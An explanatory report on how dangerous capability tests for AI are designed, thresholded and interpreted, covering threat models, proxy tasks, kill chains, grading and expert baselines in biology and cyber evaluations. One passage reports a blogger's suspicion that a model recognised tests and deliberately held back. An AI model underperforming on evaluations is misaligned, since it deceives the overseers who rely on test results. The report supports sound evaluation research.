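# Expert judgment in the design, thresholds and interpretation of dangerous capability tests for AI

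## What is a dangerous capability test, and at which steps does someone have to judge?

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during development and before release, mostly in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Testers can't stage such an event, so they measure what a model can do on safe tasks and infer what a malicious user might achieve with it.

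A test result therefore describes potential. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed method for testing language models, points out that whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filter on its output. The result is also little guide to whether a model would attempt harm of its own accord, which researchers test separately. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that writes fluent propaganda helps a propagandist less than it seems to if the propagandist has no audience.

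Test results have consequences because of safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. By April 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers. The core of such a policy is the capability threshold, the level of ability, stated in words, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them even while it is still in development. (The text dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

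### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest an attacker. A computer can mark the answers, and a developer can finish a round of such tests in days. The drawback is that knowing the answers is not enough to carry out an attack.

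In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools and works through many steps by itself. The usual agent task for testing cyber capabilities is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these exercises reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks.

Human uplift trials measure how much better a person performs with the model than the same person would with other tools. Since a person who has done a task once is no longer a beginner at it, researchers usually estimate this uplift by comparing two groups, one with the model and one without. The result depends heavily on the task. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. It also describes a trial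 in which 153 participants did actual laboratory work, which found no significant effect on completing the whole sequence. Both results can be right, because the model could help people write a plan even if the lack of a plan was not what held them back in the laboratory. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what a 2026 model would do.

Expert red-teaming is the least standardised kind of test. Specialists play the attacker, probe the model freely and report what they got from it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains why the right specialists are hard to find in biology. Most skilled red-teamers may be unable to tell whether an answer about biology is harmful, and most biologists have little practice at manipulating a model. OpenAI therefore puts them in teams together for the most sophisticated work.

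### From an imagined harm to a designation

A dangerous capability test starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm and how. Historical records can show what past attackers tried and where they got stuck, but someone still has to decide which imagined attacks are credible enough to test for. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. The company tracks a capability most closely only if the risk is plausible, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, either immediate or irreversible, and measurable. Because the risk must be measurable, a serious harm can drop off the main list if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier partly because no one can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

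The next step is setting the capability threshold. Data can establish what a person with a given level of training can already do with search engines and textbooks, but someone has to judge how much extra help is too much, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable. Someone also has to choose the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline stays fixed while ordinary tools improve. A developer that compared the same model with last year's models would find less uplift.

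Then someone chooses a proxy task, a safer or simpler task used in place of the harmful activity. Domain experts try to identify the bottleneck, the skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, and testers build a harmless task that needs the same skill. Experiments can show whether scores on a simple proxy correlate with success in a more realistic simulation, but not whether either correlates with success at the harmful activity itself. If the experts identify the wrong bottleneck, a model may fail the test and still help an attacker in a way nobody examined.

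Once the task is fixed, testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, give it software tools and vary the instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that differences in elicitation changed results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. Testers can see from the data whether the last round of effort raised the score, but they have to judge when to stop, which depends on how much effort they expect from a real attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' policies, gave one developer 50 per cent on this point. Its policy listed elicitation methods but offered no evidence that they matched what an attacker would do.

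The next step is grading, which is mechanical for multiple-choice questions once someone has written the answer key. For a long written answer or a partly completed task, a person must first decide what counts as success. METR gives partial credit on some difficult research tasks, so a model can earn a respectable score without finishing any of them.

Testers then compare the score with an indicative threshold, a score that the developer treats as a sign, though not proof, that the model has reached a capability threshold. The comparison is arithmetic, but choosing the indicative threshold takes judgment, and the Frontier Model Forum counts it among the hardest parts of the process. Developers often base it on the scores of human experts. If a novice with the model performs well below expert level, the developer takes this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum notes that this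 reasoning assumes risk becomes unacceptable only once people get close to expert ability.

A developer's test results may not agree. Statistics can give the margin of error on each one, but not how much a high score on a question set should weigh against a weak result in a laboratory. OpenAI puts the results in a report to its Safety Advisory Group and describes the decision as reflecting "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

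The last step is the designation, the formal decision on whether to treat a model as having reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group isn't bound by the scores. If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the group "may conclude" that it lacks the capability, and if the model exceeds one, the group still has to weigh how sound the test was. The group's recommendations on safeguards then go to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

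Outsiders can see some of these steps more clearly than others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, notes that the framework sets out thresholds but not the details of the tests. Readers have to look for those details in the system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes alongside individual models.

### Showing a capability and ruling one out

One clean success, such as breaking into a well-protected test system unaided, is enough to establish that a model has a capability. Concluding that a model lacks a capability is a much larger claim, because it covers every prompt, tool and method that testers did not try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that gaps in testing create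 uncertainty and do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

OpenAI made both kinds of statement about one model within a month, first about the limits of its evidence and then about the model itself. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests of its unreleased model Astra, "in addition to expert assessments", meant that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and run further tests, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold.

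Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this asymmetry mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale and suppose that an AI system has a true level $y$ that nobody can see. Testers run tests aimed at different levels, and their estimate $\hat{y}$ is the highest level at which a test detects the capability. The model assumes that tests aimed above the true level always come back negative, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level.

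How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, $r(u)$, the rate at which they detect danger around level $u$. For any level $x$ below the true one, the chance that the estimate comes out at $x$ or lower is

$$P(\hat{y} \le x) = \exp\left(-\int_x^y r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity between $x$ and the true value. The higher the total, the less likely it is that every test in that range misses.

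The worked example uses a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5. A detection rate of 0.5 per unit reproduces the figures for the weaker set of tests. At that rate, a system that has reached 10 goes undetected above the threshold with probability $e^{-0.5 \times 5}$, or about 0.08. If the testers run out of money for hard tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, that probability rises to $e^{-(0.5 + 0.4)}$, or about 0.4. If the threshold is also in the thinly tested region, the chance of a miss can exceed 80 per cent. In all three cases the testers would report the same result, that they detected nothing above the threshold.

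So concluding "there is probably nothing there" from "we found nothing" requires a value for $r$, and running a test does not reveal its sensitivity. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer the rate from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another testing organisation. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their model explains why negative results are weak evidence and how they get weaker, but it can't put a probability on any actual AI system. OpenAI takes a similar position without the mathematics. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

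A test result can also overstate danger, so it is an imperfect lower bound. Tests produce false positives, for example when a model has seen the answers in its training data. Even a valid result is a lower bound only on performance on the proxy task. The organisers of an uplift trial give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone, so success in the trial may overstate the danger outside it.

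In practice, developers rule out a capability by adding a premise to the test results. They argue that the model lacks a skill that every route to the harm requires, or that it scores below an older model they already judged safe. Either argument can be good, but it is only as good as its premise, which comes from people's understanding of the threat.

### Replacing judgment or organising it

On one view, the tests replace judgment. Experts design the task and fix the pass mark in advance, and the score then determines the verdict, so a different committee with the same results would reach the same one. Some current practice fits this view. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds beforehand and wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. Some developers also write down their scoring rules and analysis plan before testing begins, so that nobody can adjust the criteria after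 seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixing these in advance is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it.

The rival position is that the tests only organise experts' judgment. Experts build their beliefs about attackers, bottlenecks and resemblance into a test before the first question is asked, and they use judgment again at the end. The test arranges these beliefs in a form that others can inspect. OpenAI wrote that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways". In a milder version of this position, a result can still surprise the experts and change their minds. In a harsher version, they explain away whatever doesn't suit them. Bova and colleagues list this failure among the barriers to good testing, describing how people dismiss an early warning as a false positive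 and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

Only cases where the score and the experts' expectations disagree can distinguish between these positions. If the designation still follows the score, the test results determine it. But if people who see the same scores reach different designations, something other than the scores determines the outcome.

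## How is a safe task chosen to stand in for a weapon or a cyberattack?

Experts divide an imagined attack into stages and choose which stages to test before the model is given any questions. Those choices largely determine what evaluators can learn from its answers.

### Dividing an attack into stages

Security researchers use "kill chain" to mean an ordered list of the things an attacker must get right. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a kill chain for biological attacks with six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. According to the paper, the main barrier to ideation is the need for information. Acquisition and delivery are limited mainly by physical obstacles, and evasion by institutions that screen and monitor. The main barrier to enhancement and formulation is the need for tacit knowledge, the skill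 people gain through practice and find hard to put into words.

Other experts divide the same attack differently. Anterola and colleagues based their list mainly on OpenAI's, which has five stages, ends with release and omits evasion. A tester who works from OpenAI's list has no particular reason to ask whether a model could help an attacker avoid detection. The labels are also imprecise. Anterola and colleagues attribute enhancement to tacit knowledge in one place and treat it as partly a matter of information in another. This affects testing because a written exam can cover the informational part of a stage and miss the rest.

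When they sorted the existing biology tests by stage, they found that most measure ideation and parts of enhancement. On some ideation question sets, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that the questions no longer distinguish between them. There is no agreed way to test AI on formulation and delivery, which they consider the stages with the highest potential consequences, and none of the candidate measures they reviewed was specific to delivery. Cost and safety probably explain much of this pattern, since a question about background knowledge is cheap and fairly harmless to ask, while a realistic test of a late stage could itself be dangerous.

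A tester can also ask for a plan of the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which some teams planned with a language model and others with only the internet. Judges found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. Such an exercise covers every stage, but only on paper, and a single score for each plan doesn't show where the model helped.

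Some newer tests cover later steps in the chain. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* combines knowledge questions, free probing by the biosecurity nonprofit's scientists, and multi-step computer tasks. The tasks included writing code for a laboratory robot and getting past the screening that suppliers apply to orders. They touch on acquisition and evasion, though writing code for a robot is still some way from doing the work by hand.

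### How much each stage matters

If an attacker has to pass every stage, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Anterola and colleagues write it as

$$P_{\text{success}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of passing stage $i$ for an attacker who has already passed all the earlier ones.

Suppose an attacker without AI passes ideation with probability 0.5, acquisition with 0.3, enhancement with 0.2, formulation with 0.2 and delivery with 0.3. These numbers are invented and cover only the first five stages, leaving out evasion. The chance of passing all five is their product, 0.0018, or slightly under two successes in a thousand attempts. If a model raises ideation from 0.5 to 0.9, the product becomes 0.00324, which is 1.8 times as high. If the model instead raises formulation from 0.2 to 0.6, the product becomes 0.0054, which is three times as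 high.

Both improvements add 0.4 to one stage, but because the stage probabilities are multiplied, the same increase raises the total most where the attacker was weakest. Since no probability can exceed 1, even perfect help with ideation could only double the total in this example, while perfect help with formulation would multiply it by five. A developer that tested only ideation would see a large jump when ideation improved and no change when formulation improved, even though the improvement in formulation is more dangerous.

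The same arithmetic can be reassuring, because if the physical stages stay very hard, a model that knows everything about the early ones may barely change the outcome. Anterola and colleagues accept this reasoning but argue that it could stop applying, because the later barriers are eroding. They point to research systems that already help with hands-on work, including one that connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots in the laboratory. None of these systems has demonstrated a complete attack, but they conclude that someone has to keep checking whether the hardest stages are still hard.

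The condition in the definition of $p_i$ is easy to overlook. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and pass each of two stages with probability 0.8, while the other half are unskilled and pass each with probability 0.1. The average probability of passing is 0.45 at each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives about 0.20. But most groups that pass the first stage are skilled, so the real chance of passing both is 0.325, the average of 0.64 and 0.01. A tester who recruited fresh volunteers for each stage and multiplied the results would understate the danger. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this problem by estimating the probabilities separately for each type of attacker. Their estimates for biology remain expert guesses, because there are almost no real attacks to check them against.

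### When there is more than one way through

The product formula treats each stage as a single gate. Anterola and colleagues argue that acquisition and delivery are different, because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. For these stages they use

$$p_{\text{stage}} = 1 - \prod_{r} \left(1 - p_{\text{route},r}\right)$$

which is one minus the chance that every route fails.

In the invented example, acquisition had a probability of 0.3. If that figure covers only the most obvious route, and two others have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.504, so the probability for the stage is about 0.5. The total for the attack rises from 0.0018 to roughly 0.0030 only because someone has listed two more routes, not because a model has improved.

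A model's failure on one route is therefore weak evidence about the stage. Having other routes also reduces the effect of improving one. If a model doubles the chance of success on the main route from 0.3 to 0.6, the total chance doubles when that is the only route, but rises by a factor of only about 1.4 when the other two are available. So two experts who agree about every test score could still disagree about uplift because they have different lists of routes in mind.

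The second formula can err in the other direction because it assumes that failures on different routes are independent. A person who fails on one route for lack of skill will probably fail on the others for the same reason. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether acquisition and delivery offer enough alternative routes, treating this as a contested expert judgment. They suspect the answer depends on who the attacker is.

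### The assumptions between a proxy task and the harm

If a model fails the chosen task, a developer still needs several premises to conclude that the model can't help with the real attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these premises for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and the nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The template covers only the simplest kind of argument, "inability", which is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

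The argument begins with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this claim down into risk models, each combining an attacker, a means of attack and a target. In one example, an AI system helps a person with no technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer then picks proxy tasks that require the same skills, usually capture-the-flag exercises, and decides how to run them. The argument ends with a claim that someone can check directly, for instance that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks.

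Goemans and colleagues state the assumption behind each step from the overall risk to a test task. Breaking the risk into risk models, for example, works only if the list covers everything important. Nobody can test every possible attack, so they propose testing the easiest ones, because a model that can't enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a sophisticated one. That inference is less safe for AI models, whose skills develop unevenly, than for people, who mostly learn the basics first. For example, Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Anthropic's model Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, while its advantage at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget was less clear.

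The template also assumes that several risks, each acceptable alone, don't add up to an unacceptable one. It doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, which a developer may be unable to foresee. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the argument if monitoring reveals any. Part of the case for releasing the model therefore depends on evidence that will be available only once people are using it.

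The most important assumption is that the proxy tasks and test conditions are representative of the real task. A developer relies on this when replacing "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" with "the model failed this set of vulnerability tasks". Goemans and colleagues say developers can support the assumption with expert opinion or baseline experiments. One such experiment might check that experienced professionals outscore apprentices on the tasks. That would be useful evidence about people, but it might not apply to models. A person who can solve hard security puzzles has usually learned other skills too, such as how to recover when a plan goes wrong. A model might solve the puzzles without those skills, or have the skills but fail the puzzles because of their format.

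Goemans and colleagues admit that some of the claims in the template could turn out to be false. The template helps critics point to the particular assumption they doubt. It also lists known ways the argument could fail, which its diagrams call "defeaters".

A developer can no longer make an inability argument once its model succeeds at the tasks. Success doesn't prove that the model could carry out the real attack, but the developer needs a different argument, such as that safeguards will stop misuse. OpenAI is already in this position with Astra, which it believes has Critical cyber capability.

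### Can laboratory skill be written down?

In biology, much of the doubt about proxy tasks stems from a dispute over how much attackers need tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to write down. Written questions can test only what somebody can write down. If attackers mostly fail because they lack practical skill, a model could answer every question correctly and still leave a beginner unable to do the lab work. High scores are far more worrying if practical skill is a weaker barrier than biologists suppose.

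In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the need for shared know-how is a strong barrier to making these weapons. Even programmes with money and trained scientists struggled, she argues, because teams built this know-how by working side by side, and secrecy and poor management kept their members apart. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel criticises threat assessments that concentrate on materials and published methods and overlook the craft and teamwork needed to make those methods work. On this view, getting a written procedure from a journal or an AI model is easier than making it work.

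In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments which treat tacit knowledge as a barrier and rely on inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. In the preprint, they call it a mistake to assume that developing a biological weapon requires skills that people can't easily put into words. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. According to Anterola and colleagues, the paper also reports that current models can guide a user through a demanding piece of laboratory virology. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise lists substituting for "previously tacit knowledge" among the ways language models could help inexperienced actors.

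Neither side's cases fit the question exactly. The Norwegian bomb-maker shows that a determined person can manage difficult practical chemistry, but he was chosen as an example because he succeeded, and an explosive is not a biological weapon. The scientists in the older programmes had no assistant to answer questions at every step, so their difficulties are weaker evidence about someone who has one.

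Part of the disagreement seems to come from using "tacit" for two things. Some laboratory knowledge is unwritten, but experienced colleagues pass it on in conversation. A co-author of the Virology Capabilities Test said in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the test targets this kind. A model that answers the test's questions well has evidently acquired some of it. Other skills, such as the feel for a delicate manipulation, may be impossible to put into words, and only a person working at a bench can show whether a model helps with those. The null result of the 153-person laboratory trial suggests that some barrier remained, at least with the models of the time.

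A tester must take a position on this before choosing a task. A tester persuaded by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel would build the proxy around hands-on work and discount high scores on written questions, while one persuaded by Brent and McKelvey would treat those scores as a warning in themselves.

### From puzzles to a whole network

Cyber testers have an advantage over biology testers because they can build a harmless copy of much of the target. A practice network can run the same kind of software as a real one, and an attack on it hurts nobody. Testers must still decide how much of an attack to include.

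A capture-the-flag exercise includes very little of a real cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that even expert-level exercises test specific skills in isolation. Real attacks string together dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. Mythos Preview solves 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

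AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network on which a model can attempt an attack from beginning to end. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

A long chain is much harder to complete than any of its steps because the probability of finishing it is the product of the probabilities of completing each step. If a model had to complete 32 independent steps without retries, it would finish about 3 per cent of the time with a 0.9 probability of success at each step, and about 52 per cent of the time with 0.98. These figures only illustrate the effect, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry. But a modest gain in reliability, which might be barely noticeable on separate puzzles, can turn a model that almost never completes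 an attack into one that often does.

Scores have risen quickly. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, though on a smaller budget than later models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but neither completed the attack. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and sometimes completed it. In AISI's own figures, GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview finished in only 3 of 10, so a result can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

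Anterola and colleagues give GPT-5.5 a lower count, 2 of 10. They attribute the number to OpenAI's system card, and it is unclear why it differs from AISI's. With so few attempts, one extra success changes little. They calculate that 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The budget of tokens (small chunks of text) can matter more. They report gains of up to 59 per cent when models could process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes on one budget might finish on a larger one.

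The range leaves out some of what a real attacker has to do. Every model starts from the same fixed way into the network, which makes scores comparable but means the model doesn't have to find its own way in. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* also quotes AISI as saying that the model "was explicitly directed and given network access". AISI described the networks as vulnerable, so success on them doesn't establish that the model could successfully attack a well-defended organisation.

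The fixed entrance matters because experts expect AI to be especially useful for getting in. Anterola and colleagues compare the range with a separate study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which specialists estimated that AI would help most at two stages, initial access and execution (running malicious code). On the range, models got stuck when moving between machines and when taking data out. The two attacks have different goals, so the findings don't contradict each other. But a tester who relied on the range alone would learn almost nothing about how much AI helps with initial access.

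### A simulated laboratory

Biology has no full equivalent of the cyber range, though OpenAI has begun to use tests that are more like one. In an earlier OpenAI project, GPT-5 suggested improvements to a laboratory procedure and revised them as experimental results came in. The company chose a benign experimental system, limited the scope of the task, and used the model's behaviour to inform its biosecurity assessments.

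OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, describes a more ambitious test by an outside group, Sequitur Research. Turner (2026) quotes the description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and design a two-part assessment to check its initial findings. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started.

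This covers much of what a written exam misses, especially recovering from mistakes, but it depends on new assumptions. A simulation can include only the mishaps its designers thought of, and if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, the ones that matter most are hard to write down. Sequitur also assumed an advanced facility with ample resources, so the result applies more to a well-equipped group than to a beginner working alone. The test also doesn't show how closely success with harmless organisms tracks success with dangerous ones.

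OpenAI tested ideation much more directly. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to elicit sensitive ideas from a version of the model without the usual safeguards, using simple prompts that an untrained adversary might try. They judged the model weak at producing such ideas. The test needed no proxy because the harmful output at this stage is information, which testers can keep confidential. But that confidentiality also prevents outsiders from examining the answers the experts judged.

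Biology tests gave different results for the same model. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own tests showed slight declines or small gains compared with GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. A simpler possibility is that the tests measured different skills and the model had improved mainly at long, practical work. The published scores are not enough to show which explanation is right. OpenAI listed Sequitur's test among its "additional informational assessments" and had no indicative threshold for it, so it had not decided in advance how large an improvement would be concerning.

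## How do expert baselines, answer keys and graders shape a score?

Two teams can set a model the same task, read the same output and report different scores. They might disagree about what a complete answer contains, which people the model has to beat, or how to score a refusal.

### Marking long answers out of ten

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage into which OpenAI divides a biological attack. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the trial is now of interest mainly for how it scored written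 answers.

Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and wrote a rubric for each, listing in detail what a good answer must contain. The graders scored each answer on separate ten-point scales for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation.

Gryphon's accuracy score gave participants who missed an early step no credit for more advanced steps in the same category, because a real attempt would have failed at that point. For example, an answer that left out only the second of four sequential steps would get one-quarter of the marks, rather than the three-quarters it would get if every correct step counted. The rule makes sense if a mistake ends the attempt, but a real attacker might notice the problem and look up the missing step.

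A virologist with more than ten years' experience assessing threats marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second outside expert confirmed the marks, and OpenAI then checked them with an AI grader. Blind marking stops a grader from favouring one group, but it can't remove differences in how people write. Participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI pointed out that people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. So the gains in completeness, 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, may partly reflect differences in how much people wrote down rather than how much they learned.

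With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. We therefore can't tell from this trial how much of the difference came from expertise and how much from the version.

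### Why OpenAI doubted its significance tests

None of these gains was statistically significant. A gain is significant if one that large would rarely appear by chance when the model makes no difference. OpenAI compared several measures across several tasks, so it applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for each comparison stricter as the number of comparisons grows. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed.

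An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each group had about 25 people. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level requires a gap of roughly 0.7 points. Correcting for ten comparisons raises the required gap to about 1.1 points. The same gain of 0.88 points is therefore statistically significant in the single test but not after the correction.

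OpenAI doubted that statistical significance was a good measure of danger. Standard methods mainly protect researchers from claiming an effect that isn't there, but in a test for danger, overlooking a real effect could do far more harm than a false alarm. The trial was also so small that it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI kept it small partly for safety, since every run exposes more people to information about biological threats.

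In a large enough trial, even a gain of 0.1 points would be statistically significant, but someone would still have to decide whether a gain of that size makes an attack more likely. OpenAI wrote that it was uncertain how meaningful its results were, and that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

OpenAI counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were not statistically significant. In principle, only a 10 meant that someone had completed the step, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, so those cut-offs didn't allow a useful comparison. The choice of 8 therefore depended partly on how participants scored and partly on what the experts considered worrying.

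### Agreement between graders

A rubric reduces disagreement between graders, but they still have to decide whether a vague sentence counts as a required step. The usual check is to have two people mark the same answers independently and see how often they agree. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 trial does not report an agreement rate. Asking a second expert to confirm marks after seeing them is a weaker check than asking that expert to mark the answers independently.

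The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when most answers fail. Say two graders mark 100 answers, each passes 10, and they agree on 90. That sounds good, but graders who passed answers at random at the same rate would agree on 82 of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both graders passed only five of the same answers. Passing answers matter most in a dangerous capability test, so this disagreement is serious.

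Expert marking is slow and expensive, which makes AI graders attractive for tests that developers repeat often. A developer can check an AI grader by having experts mark a sample of the same answers, but a grader that agrees with the experts on most answers can still bias the score. Suppose experts would pass 78 per cent of a model's answers, and the AI grader wrongly fails 1 per cent of the good answers and wrongly passes 15 per cent of the bad ones. The grader would agree with the experts on about 96 per cent of the answers, but the model would score 80.5 per cent instead of 78 per cent, which would put it above an indicative threshold of 80 per cent.

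A change of grader can also look like a change in the model. In its section on disallowed content, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that graders, datasets and policies change over time, and cautions against directly comparing its results with scores outside its table. The same caution applies to biology scores over time if the developer has changed the grader or the questions between tests.

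### What "better than experts" means

The Virology Capabilities Test, first published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test now has 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the expert baseline on the test at 21.6 per cent and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61 per cent. On the 107 questions that need no image, the expert score is 21.1 per cent. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about eight questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to selected organisations in June 2026, had scored about 54 per cent when SecureBio ran it without OpenAI's Codex software.

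An expert baseline this low makes it unclear how far to trust the answer key. On a typical question, most of the experts didn't give the answer that the authors and reviewers had agreed was right. The questions may be very hard or very specialised, or some answers may reflect the habits of particular laboratories, so that a competent virologist trained elsewhere would disagree.

The models' scores are some evidence that the answer key is sound. If many of its answers were arbitrary, a model could hardly match 61 per cent of them unless it had seen the key or found a shortcut, such as a pattern in the wording of correct options. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 per cent on a second version of the test, which SecureBio made more resistant to shortcuts, so shortcuts are a less likely explanation for the high score.

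The format of a test can also widen the gap in scores between models and people. SecureBio's knowledge tests use both open answers, which graders mark with a rubric, and multiple-response questions, for which the model must select every correct option. If a multiple-response question has five options and an expert judges each one correctly with probability 0.75, the expert's chance of getting all five right is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. For a model that judges each option correctly with probability 0.9, the chance is about 59 per cent. The model's score is two and a half times the expert's, although the model is only 1.2 times as reliable on a single option. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first sounds much more alarming.

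The baseline also depends on how well the questions match each expert's speciality. A virologist who has spent years on one family of viruses may do well on questions about it but guess on most others. If every expert answered questions from the whole field, a model could beat them all by knowing a little about everything. Beating specialists on questions in their own specialities would be much stronger evidence of skill. A threat model also has to specify which comparison matters, because an attacker with one project needs deep knowledge of that project and little else.

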